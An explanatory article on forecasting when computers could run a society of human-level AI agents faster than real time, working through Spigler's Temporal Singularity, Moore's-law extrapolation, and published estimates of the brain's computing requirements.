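# Dating AGI-scale simulations by extrapolating Moore's law

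## What is being dated, and the formula behind the date

Dating an AGI-scale simulation means estimating the year in which computers will be fast enough to run a small society of artificial agents, each about as capable as a human. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, software with a person's breadth of mental ability. A forecaster picks a figure for the computing that one human-level mind requires, multiplies it by the number of agents, and assumes that computers will keep improving at a steady rate.

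The clearest example is in a single paragraph of Spigler's short paper *The Temporal Singularity* (2018). Spigler estimated that running tens to hundreds of AGI agents faster than real time might require as little as 10^18 to 10^21 floating-point operations per second. If Moore's law held, he wrote, the world's most powerful supercomputer could reach that speed between 2020 and 2040, and a home workstation between 2055 and 2075. "Faster than real time" means that the agents live through more than one simulated day for every day outside. The speed-up is the ratio of simulated time to outside time.

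### Why Spigler wanted a date

Spigler thought such a society might not stay at its initial speed. His argument starts from the fact that the same program finishes sooner on a faster machine. An agent that thinks at human pace on one computer would get through ten days of thinking in a day on a computer ten times as fast. The physical world would not speed up to match, so the agent would need a simulated environment running at its own pace. Researchers already run agents in sped-up simulations on a small scale. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error, an agent practising an Atari game can process thousands of frames a second on a desktop computer, while a human player sees 15 to 60.

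If the simulation contains many agents, different enough to attack a problem in different ways, and they work on science and technology, some of what they improve will be computers and the algorithms they run on. Each improvement makes the simulation faster, so the next one takes less outside time. Spigler defines the Temporal Singularity as the moment when someone starts a simulation capable of setting off this runaway process. His dates therefore refer to the start of the simulation, and the thousands or millions of years of simulated history he imagines would come afterwards.

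The older idea of a technological singularity usually involves minds that grow more intelligent. Spigler's doesn't require this, because his agents could pull ahead through speed alone. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, had already distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and Spigler names him as the most notable forerunner.

Hutter also repeats a short version of the feedback argument. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Hutter calls this Solomonoff's law, after the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

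Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked with a pair of equations:

dc/dt = s × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and s is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as that spending can buy machines. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to c, with A set so that the human community alone would double x every four years. If s is 0.1 (enough, at starting prices, to add a tenth of the human community each year), c goes to infinity after about eleven years. Solomonoff wrote that results like this usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over those years.

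If the feedback works at all, computers will keep a steady doubling time only up to the threshold, which is why the threshold year matters. Spigler adds that the first government or company to reach it would have a clear competitive advantage even at moderate speed-ups, and that people outside would find it hard to keep track of what was happening inside.

### The minimal simulation

Spigler defines the "minimal simulation" as the smallest system that could start the process. He requires it to solve problems well enough to compete with teams of human experts, whether through speed, more capable agents or a larger number of agents. Even a small advantage over ordinary research might be enough, because progress compounds.

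This definition does not specify a number of agents. The "tens to hundreds" appear later, in the paragraph with the dates, and Spigler does not argue for them. His only worked figure is 10^16 × 100 = 10^18, where 10^16 is a mid-range estimate for one human brain. That is enough for 100 agents in real time, or 10 agents at ten times real time. So at the bottom of his range, a society of 100 agents runs no faster than the outside world, and a society of 10 does about the work of 100 people.

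That would probably not be enough to speed up the computer industry. Bostrom (1998) mentions in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that it took about 400 engineers to produce a single new chip. Solomonoff thought that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for advances in computer science, and he estimated the price of 10,000 artificial ones. Running 10,000 agents in real time at 10^16 each takes 10^20, which is near the top of Spigler's range, so the upper part of the range is easier to defend than the lower part.

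Spigler's largest caveat concerns software. He calls AGI a likely core requirement, though he thinks a narrow system with superhuman skill at improving computers might be enough to start the process. He says that nobody knows whether AGI is possible, but he sees no strong reason why it should not be. The predictions he cites cluster around 2040, with some as early as 2029, and he warns that the field has a poor record with such predictions. His own dates are for hardware, and a machine of 10^18 FLOP/s could not simulate anyone without a suitable program. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who made similar forecasts, also called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", in a line that appears in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

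The other caveats concern the world around the agents. If their keepers had to stop them from discovering that they live in a simulation, the simulated physics might have to be perfect, which would take a prohibitive amount of computing power. Spigler doubts that this would be necessary. He also concedes that experiments, maintenance and manufacturing would still happen outside at the ordinary pace, which may limit how much speed-up is useful. He proposes alternating fast theoretical work inside the simulation with rounds of prototyping and testing outside, whose results go back in. Mathematics and computer science would need fewer such rounds than most fields.

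### Units and rates of growth

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Adding or multiplying two such numbers counts as one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A petaflop machine performs 10^15 per second, and an exaflop machine performs 10^18.

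The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a standard test, High Performance Linpack (HPL). Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, was the first machine to pass an exaflop on that test, scoring 1.102 exaflops in May 2022, according to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). In November 2026 the leader was LineShine in Shenzhen, at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Supercomputers have therefore passed the bottom of Spigler's range, at least on this benchmark. Reaching the top would take about 455 machines as fast as LineShine.

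10^21 is a thousand times 10^18, a gap that is easy to miss in print because the two look much alike. The brain estimates that Spigler quotes run from 10^13 to 10^25, a range of twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and he works from a figure in the lower part of that range.

The growth term in the formula comes from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points and projected that the number of components on a chip would double every twelve months for ten years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965*). Forecasting simulations requires a trend in arithmetic speed, or speed per dollar, rather than in component counts. Bostrom therefore proposed keeping the name but applying it to computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, and he calculated with doubling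 times of both 12 and 18 months. Spigler gives no doubling time and writes only that Moore's law continues.

The choice matters a good deal over long stretches, as these waiting times show.

| Growth needed | Doublings | Wait if speed doubles every year | Every 18 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 10.0 years | 14.9 years | 19.9 years |
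| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 19.9 years | 29.9 years | 39.9 years |

Spigler's requirement spans a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. With a two-year doubling time, that would take about twenty years, which is the width of each of his two windows.

### The formula

Spigler gives his assumptions in words. Written out, they come to two lines. The first is the requirement:

R = B × N × S × (1 + E)

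B is the brain-equivalent compute, the FLOP/s needed to match one human brain in real time. N is the number of agents and S is the speed-up. E is the environment overhead, the computing used for the simulated world as a fraction of the computing used for the agents. It multiplies everything else because the world has to run at the same speed as the agents in it. Spigler assumes that E is negligible and that the total grows in proportion to both N and S.

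The second line is the date:

Date = Y + D × log2(R / C)

Y is the starting year, C the FLOP/s of the chosen machine in that year, and D the doubling time in years. After t years of steady growth, the machine has a speed of C × 2^(t/D). Setting that speed equal to R and solving for t gives the number of years to add to Y. The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings between the machine's starting speed and the requirement.

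This example uses invented round numbers. Suppose a brain requires 10^15 FLOP/s and the simulation runs 50 agents at a speed-up of 10. Simulating their world takes as much computation as simulating the agents, so E is 1. Then R = 10^15 × 50 × 10 × 2 = 10^18 FLOP/s. If a laboratory has a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2026 and such machines double in speed every two years, it needs a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, and the date is 2046.

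Some changes to these inputs hardly move the date. With 100 agents it becomes 2048, and with an environment that needs no compute it becomes 2044. A brain figure ten times higher has a larger effect, adding about six and a half years and pushing the date to around 2053. But a doubling time of one year brings it forward to 2036, because the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, while B, N, S and E are all inside the logarithm. People who disagree tenfold about the brain can therefore still arrive at dates within a decade of each other, while a modest disagreement about the growth rate can separate their dates by more than that.

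The same formula also dates the simpler case of simulating a single brain in real time, where N and S are both 1 and E is 0. We can check it against Bostrom's paper, which starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and uses 10^14 as the lower figure for the brain. The ratio is about 67, or six doublings, which gives the start of 2004 if doubling takes 12 months and the start of 2007 if it takes 18. Bostrom gave 2004 and 2008, so he evidently rounded.

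### Earlier dates of the same kind

The method goes back at least to the 1970s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at about a trillion operations per second, charted the falling price of transistors, and estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary computing power in about ten years. In 1985, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million and assumed the price would halve every four years, so that the price of 10,000 such machines would fall from $100 billion to $100 million in forty years. Bostrom asked when the best supercomputer would match one brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, thought the supercomputer was the wrong machine to watch, since nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person. He looked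 instead for a $1,000 machine that could match a brain, which he expected in the 2020s. Kurzweil's 2005 book, in its appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, put the $1,000 brain at about 2023 and ten billion brains for the same price at about 2049. Solomonoff and Kurzweil had already multiplied one brain up to a population. Spigler added the speed-up as a second multiplier, so that the same computing power can go towards more agents or faster ones. He took his highest brain figures from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 report on whole brain emulation (running a detailed software copy of a particular brain).

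## Choosing the brain-equivalent compute

Spigler's brain figures span twelve orders of magnitude partly because they are estimates of different things. The highest, 10^25, is for copying a brain down to its chemistry. Figures near the bottom, such as Moravec's 10^14, are for a program that does a brain's work with as little computation as possible. Treating them all as estimates of one quantity therefore overstates the uncertainty.

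A brain-equivalent program can have one of three goals. It matches a brain's behaviour if it does the same tasks equally well, and nothing inside it has to resemble a neuron. It matches a brain's function if its parts reproduce what neurons, or groups of neurons, compute. It copies a brain if it reproduces one person's brain closely enough to carry over that person's memories and character. The compute required usually rises in that order, because each goal allows fewer shortcuts than the last. Spigler's agents have to compete with teams of human experts, so they only need to match behaviour.

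Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed the published estimates for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any mental task a human brain can do, even if a better design would need fewer. He thinks the usual phrase, the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, is too vague to estimate. He compares the problem to building a brick bridge that does the same job as a steel one. Nobody can say how many bricks the steel is equivalent to, but studying the steel bridge might reveal a number that would be enough.

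His conditions apply to every figure below. The right software must already exist, and the machine needs enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep its arithmetic units busy. The figures are also for running a finished mind, which takes far less computation than producing one. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

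### Scaling up from the retina

One way to get a figure is to find a piece of the brain whose job software can already do, and multiply the software's cost by the ratio of the whole brain to the piece. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million neurons, and its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there. Moravec counted this as a million detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs, some of them his own, took about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video image. So the retina's work comes to:

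1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second

In the unit of the time that is 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is by his reckoning about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He admitted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together without modelling each neuron, so his figure estimates the compute needed to reproduce the brain's behaviour.

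Moravec checked his retina-based estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips, and a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to process moves as fast, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the estimate would predict a close match. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain really ran at 10^17 operations per second, Kasparov's efficiency at chess would have been about one in thirty thousand, and the result of the match doesn't rule that out.

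Both steps of the main calculation have problems too. Carlsmith notes that the retina, besides detecting edges and motion, anticipates the path of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to the level of light. Two more recent neural-network models were built to predict the firing of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that the model trained on salamander cells needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and the one trained on primate cells about 10^8, whereas Moravec assumed 1,000.

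The ratio of brain to retina depends on what one compares. Moravec's 100,000 assumes a very small retina. Dimensions that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar gave in 2010 (2,500 square millimetres by 0.16 millimetres) make its volume 0.4 cubic centimetres and the ratio just under 4,000. Sandberg objected to comparing volumes at all, since the tissues differ, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec's answer was that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Carlsmith worked out what each choice implies for the whole brain:

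| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander model (10^13) | From the primate model (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
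| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of column, and the columns correspond to different goals. Moravec's programs did a job that the retina does. The two networks reproduce the function of particular cells by matching their output spike by spike.

Carlsmith treats the two right-hand columns as weak evidence for a higher figure. He is unsure how such models would scale to a whole retina, and he suspects that they use more arithmetic than the job requires. The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels, while programs that recognise objects in colour pictures twenty times that size use about half as much. However, the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections, so a figure scaled up from it could be too low.

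### Scaling up from other software

The same method works with any task that software does about as well as people, if we can estimate what share of the brain the task uses. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler took a speech recogniser that ran on 10^9 FLOP/s and assumed that the task used at least 0.1 per cent of the brain, which implies at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation system that ran on 10^11 FLOP/s, with an assumed share of 1 per cent, gave him 10^13. He concluded that 10^15 would be enough. Kurzweil had made similar estimates in his 2005 book. He took a program that located sounds using 10^11 calculations per second, assumed that this was a thousandth of the brain's work, and got 10^14. From a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which used about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron, he got 10^15.

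Carlsmith tried it with EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies photographs about as accurately as a person does on a standard test. It takes 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that human vision can manage. He guessed that classifying images takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which itself holds perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the program would be doing the work of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. He then allowed a factor of 100, because people recognise more kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar pictures:

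10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

The answer fell to 10^13 or rose to 3 × 10^17 with other guesses for the two unknowns. Carlsmith puts very little weight on these results. The share of the visual cortex that a classifier replaces may not be a meaningful quantity, and he compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He concludes only that his other estimates are probably not far too low.

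### Counting synapses and spikes

The commonest approach starts from the brain's parts. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which reaches other neurons across junctions called synapses. One counts the synapses, multiplies by how often a spike arrives at each, and allows some amount of computing for every arrival. Bostrom's version was:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

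Bostrom rounded his estimate to 10^17 operations per second, counting each bit as one operation. He regarded this as close to an upper bound because the brain seems to have a great deal of redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which a computer wouldn't need to replicate. Moravec's figure is a thousand times lower, and Bostrom thought that optimised programs might eventually get down to it by replacing whole thousand-neuron modules. But he cautioned that if engineers can learn to build such modules only by first building a whole brain neuron by neuron, the saving will come too late to help produce the first human-level machine.

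Bostrom's figure of 100 signals per second is doubtful. Some neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 per second, and even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Energy use sets a tighter limit. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex averaging 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Bostrom's product drops to 2.5 × 10^15 with one spike per second and to 2.5 × 10^14 with 0.1, which is close to Moravec's answer.

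Kurzweil also counted synapses. He assumed 10^14 connections with a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows 200 events a second at each connection and about 10^16 a second in total. He allowed 1,000 calculations per event to capture the complicated way a neuron's branches combine their inputs, which gave 10^19 calculations a second. He meant this as an upper bound for simulating an individual personality. For functional equivalence he used 10^16, which matches his count of synaptic events but came from rounding up the estimates of 10^14 and 10^15 based on hearing and the cerebellum. A forecaster who uses Kurzweil's 10^19 for artificial researchers is therefore assuming a thousand times more compute than Kurzweil thought they would need.

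Estimates of this type range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. If the basic approach is wrong, all of them are wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

Carlsmith's own count goes as follows:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 events per second

10^13 to 10^15 events per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per event = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

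The low allowance of one FLOP per event is based on the simplest account, in which a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse. A computer can represent this with a single addition, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The high allowance of 100 FLOPs covers Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the way a spike's effect builds up and fades, with a margin for anything else the simple account omits.

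A simulation also has to compute when each neuron fires. This may take significant compute even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a neuron may need updating every millisecond, while on these figures an average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. Simulating 10^11 neurons takes 10^13 FLOP/s with the simplest artificial neuron, updated every ten milliseconds. It takes about 10^15 FLOP/s with a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns using 13 FLOPs per millisecond. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the flow of ions through the cell membrane, take about 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith thinks they are more than a simulation needs.

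Learning is one of the largest uncertainties because nobody knows what rule the brain follows when it changes its synapses. If the rule resembles the standard method for training neural networks, learning would roughly double the compute needed to run the network without it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per event, which keeps the total in the same range. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, since most are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

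He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He is a philosopher by training and says that neuroscience has no consensus on the matter.

The range stays this low only if a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one operation per update. There is also some evidence that single neurons are more complicated than in the simple models. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, which implies about 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain of such neurons.

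However, counting parts can badly overstate how much a machine computes. Carlsmith applies the method to an Nvidia V100, a graphics chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and assumed one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, lower by a factor of 200,000. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's computation in the same way. Overall, Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more persuasive than the reasons for a higher one.

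### Is 10^14 already generous?

Carlsmith's range could arguably be cut to 10^14 FLOP/s, and even that may be more than enough. The figure of 10^15 synapses assumes that every neuron has as many as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, but about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those have comparatively few. With 10^14 synapses, there would be 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events per second. One FLOP per event may also be too much. In one model of the pyramidal cell, its branches do little more than combine inputs by logical ANDs and ORs, which are far simpler than floating-point arithmetic.

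The larger reduction in compute would come from understanding the brain's method well enough to program it directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it would take vastly longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Emulators, which are programs that imitate one machine on another, provide a measured example. The Super Nintendo, a games console of 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs of the 1990s could emulate its games well enough at 25 megahertz, but an emulator that aimed to reproduce the console's behaviour faithfully in every game needed around 3 gigahertz, about a hundred times the speed. Nobody knows whether the brain allows a similar reduction, and a forecaster who assumes one is also assuming that engineers have had time to refine the software.

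The reply accepts 10^14 events per second but denies that a chip rated at 10^14 FLOP/s could run them. A graphics chip reaches its rated speed on dense matrix multiplication, in which it multiplies large blocks of numbers all at once. The brain's wiring is sparse. Most pairs of neighbouring neurons have no connection, and most of the existing connections are silent at any given moment. Dense hardware has to represent the missing connections as zeros and multiply by them anyway. If only one possible local connection in ten exists, 10^14 real synapses become 10^15 entries, and the machine may have to go through all of them 100 times a second:

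10^15 entries × 100 updates per second = 10^17 FLOP/s

That is a thousand times the original figure, before any allowance for the time spent fetching the entries from memory.

A separate argument, based on learning, gives the same number. If each synapse has about ten internal quantities that matter for memory, and each changes about 100 times a second, then simulating a synapse takes 1,000 operations per second whether or not a spike arrives. Simulating 10^14 synapses therefore again takes 10^17 operations per second.

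The two sides are partly estimating the compute for different tasks. 10^17 is a reasonable estimate for reproducing the brain's circuit neuron for neuron on chips built for dense arithmetic. A programmer who only wants to get the same work done can drop the circuit. For instance, the brain may represent an item by a scattered set of active neurons, but software could give the item a serial number.

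The remaining dispute is whether the sparse wiring is just what evolution had to do with slow cells or part of what makes the brain good at learning. Defenders of the higher figure suspect that people can learn language from far less text than a language model needs because the brain is a very large, sparse network. If they are right, a program that discards the wiring may lose an ability that artificial researchers would want. Otherwise, most of the 10^17 is wasted multiplying by zero. Carlsmith calls the zeros an engineering problem and points out that some chip designers are trying to build chips that skip them.

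### Limits from communication and energy

Two other methods avoid the question of what a synapse computes. One, from AI Impacts, estimates how much traffic the brain's connections carry, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit also used to rate computers on problems that involve moving data around a network. AI Impacts put the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The few computers it compared had about 1.7 × 10^9 TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, its equivalent is roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio, since brains and computers face different constraints on moving signals, and Carlsmith did not vet the estimate.

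Physics may also set an upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two numbers and returns one, which erases at least 8 bits, so a computer running on the same power could do at most about 10^21 of them per second. This limit is not proven, because the brain may not compute with anything like FLOPs, and a computation can in theory erase almost no bits. Still, most of the experts Carlsmith asked about it thought the true requirement was well below the limit.

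### Emulating the biology

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on whole brain emulation gives compute estimates that depend on how much biological detail the emulation includes. A model that represents populations of neurons by their average activity needs 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that represents each neuron and its spikes needs 10^18. Adding electrophysiology (the currents, voltages and ion channels within each cell) raises the estimate to 10^22, and adding the metabolome (the concentrations of the cell's working chemicals) raises it to 10^25. The estimates continue up to 10^43 for a model that includes the random behaviour of single molecules.

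The report made rough estimates of the compute needed by multiplying the number of entities to track by the FLOPs for each and by the number of time steps per second. Carlsmith noticed that the entry for spiking networks doesn't match its inputs, since 10^15 entities, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 steps per second give 10^19 FLOPs per second.

A tenfold error in the compute estimate matters much less than the choice of how detailed the brain simulation must be. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, where most attendees were enthusiasts for the idea, the consensus seemed to be that the right level of detail was somewhere between spiking networks and the metabolome, a range that spans seven orders of magnitude in compute.

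Emulation takes so much compute because the team that builds one only has to know how the brain's parts behave, not how the brain solves problems, and if they can't tell which details matter, they have to include them all. This is why it is a mistake to mix these figures with Moravec's. Someone who takes 10^14 for the hardware and then argues that the software will come from scanning a brain is applying Moravec's low estimate to a method that needs far more compute. It is also wrong to use 10^25 for agents that engineers have designed or trained, because they have no metabolism to simulate.

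Averaging is no better, because the result depends on where the range ends. The midpoint of Spigler's range, 10^13 to 10^25, is 10^19 on a logarithmic scale. Extending the range to 10^27, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking the states of protein complexes, would move the midpoint to 10^20 without any new evidence about how much computing an artificial scientist needs.

### Which figure to use

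| Source | Calculation | FLOP/s | Goal | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina at 10^9, times 100,000 | 10^14 | Behaviour | Treating the brain as a large retina |
| Carlsmith | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, 1 to 100 FLOPs each | 10^13 to 10^17, with 10^15 probably enough | Behaviour | No cost for idle synapses |
| Kurzweil, lower figure | Hearing and cerebellum programs, rounded up | 10^16 | Function | The share of the brain each program replaces |
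| AI Impacts | Brain's traffic, converted at the ratio found in computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Behaviour | Assuming that brains have the same ratio |
| Bostrom | 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses, 100 signals per second, 5 bits | 10^17, as an upper bound | Function of every neuron | The firing rate |
| Sparse circuit on dense chips | 10^15 entries, 100 updates per second | 10^17 | Function of every neuron | Keeping the brain's wiring |
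| Kurzweil, higher figure | 10^16 events, 1,000 calculations each | 10^19 | Copying a personality | The 1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Entities, FLOPs per entity, time steps | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 | Copying a brain | The level of detail |
| Landauer limit | 20 watts, 8 bits erased per FLOP | 10^21 | A ceiling | Treating the brain's steps as FLOPs |

For a society of artificial researchers, 10^15 is the best starting point because it is Carlsmith's central figure and lies between Moravec's estimate and Bostrom's bound. Forecasters should then repeat the calculation with 10^14, which fits if they expect mature software written for the machine it runs on, and with 10^17, which fits if they expect the first agents to imitate the brain's circuits on ordinary AI chips. Spigler's 10^16 falls inside this range and is a little cautious. Figures of 10^18 and above are appropriate only if the agents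 are emulated people, and forecasters who use them should also state the emulation's level of detail.

The 10^17 figure for dense chips already includes the arithmetic wasted on zeros, so also reducing the machine's speed for that waste counts it twice. Carlsmith's FLOPs are 8-bit operations, while the TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by 64-bit operations, so dividing a brain estimate by a TOP500 score overstates how far the machine is from the target.

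## From one brain to many agents running faster than real time

Spigler's formula treats the number of agents and their speed alike, so multiplying the two gives a machine's capacity in agent-years per calendar year. If simulating one brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s, his lower figure of 10^18 FLOP/s supplies 100 agent-years per calendar year.

At 10^21, the same figure per brain allows 100,000 agent-years per year. That could be 100,000 agents in real time, 1,000 agents at a speed-up of 100, or 100 agents at a speed-up of 1,000. Spigler gives no derivation for this upper figure. It would also fit 100 agents in real time if each brain needed 10^19, so readers can't tell whether the extra factor of 1,000 stands for a faster society, a larger one, or a brain that needs more compute.

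| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Agent-years per year from 10^18 | From 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10^15 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^16 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10^17 | 10 | 10,000 |

The table holds only if each extra agent needs as much compute as the last, running one agent twice as fast takes as much compute as running two, and simulating the agents' world takes almost none. Spigler assumes all three.

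### Copies that share one set of weights

An agent built like today's language models is a neural network, and everything it has learned is in a long list of numbers called weights. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a chip must read all the weights from memory and do about two operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time this takes when b copies of the network run side by side on one chip:

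time per token = the larger of (p × P / M) and (2 × P × b / C)

P is the number of weights, and p is the number of bytes each one occupies. M is the bytes the chip can read per second, and C is its FLOP/s. The left-hand term is the time spent reading the weights, and the right-hand term is the time spent on arithmetic. Only the arithmetic time grows with b, because the chip reads the weights once for all copies.

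*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives figures for a model of 70 billion weights on Nvidia's A100 chip. The weights fill 140 gigabytes. For each token, the chip would need 70 milliseconds to read them and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. A lone agent therefore gets 14 tokens a second and leaves 99.4 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. By Erdil's formula, 156 agents could share the chip before any of them slowed down. One A100 can't hold 140 gigabytes, but the proportions are the same for a group of them. For most models and chips, the slowdown begins at more than 100 agents, according to *Minions* (2025).

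So running one agent takes nearly as much hardware as running a hundred. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* applies the same reasoning to a network as large as the brain. Cannell estimates that a single graphics chip (GPU) from 2021 could do a brain's arithmetic at a brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the network. Holding it takes about 1,000 GPUs, which together can do enough arithmetic to run about 1,000 copies. Since Cannell puts the brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, 1,000 GPUs come to about 10^18 FLOP/s, which happens to be Spigler's lower figure.

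If Cannell is right, the hardware needed grows in proportion to the number of copies only from 1,000 upwards. A smaller society needs almost as much hardware as one of 1,000, and Spigler's tens to hundreds of agents all fall in this range. Multiplying 10^15 FLOP/s by 10 agents to get 10^16 FLOP/s would therefore account for only 1 per cent of the hardware needed.

The agents would also be copies of a single mind, whereas Spigler wanted a varied group. Giving the copies different instructions and reading material may make them varied enough. But if each agent learns by changing its own weights, the chips have to read a separate set for each agent, and the saving from sharing one set disappears. On Cannell's figures, 100 distinct minds would need 100,000 GPUs, which could run 1,000 copies of each. The calculation should therefore include the number of distinct minds and the number of copies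 of each as separate entries.

Even identical copies each need their own memory for their current work. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that each copy of Llama-405B, which has 405 billion weights, needs 15.75 gigabytes of its own to keep 64,000 tokens of text in view. For 32 copies, that comes to 504 gigabytes, more than the weights themselves take up.

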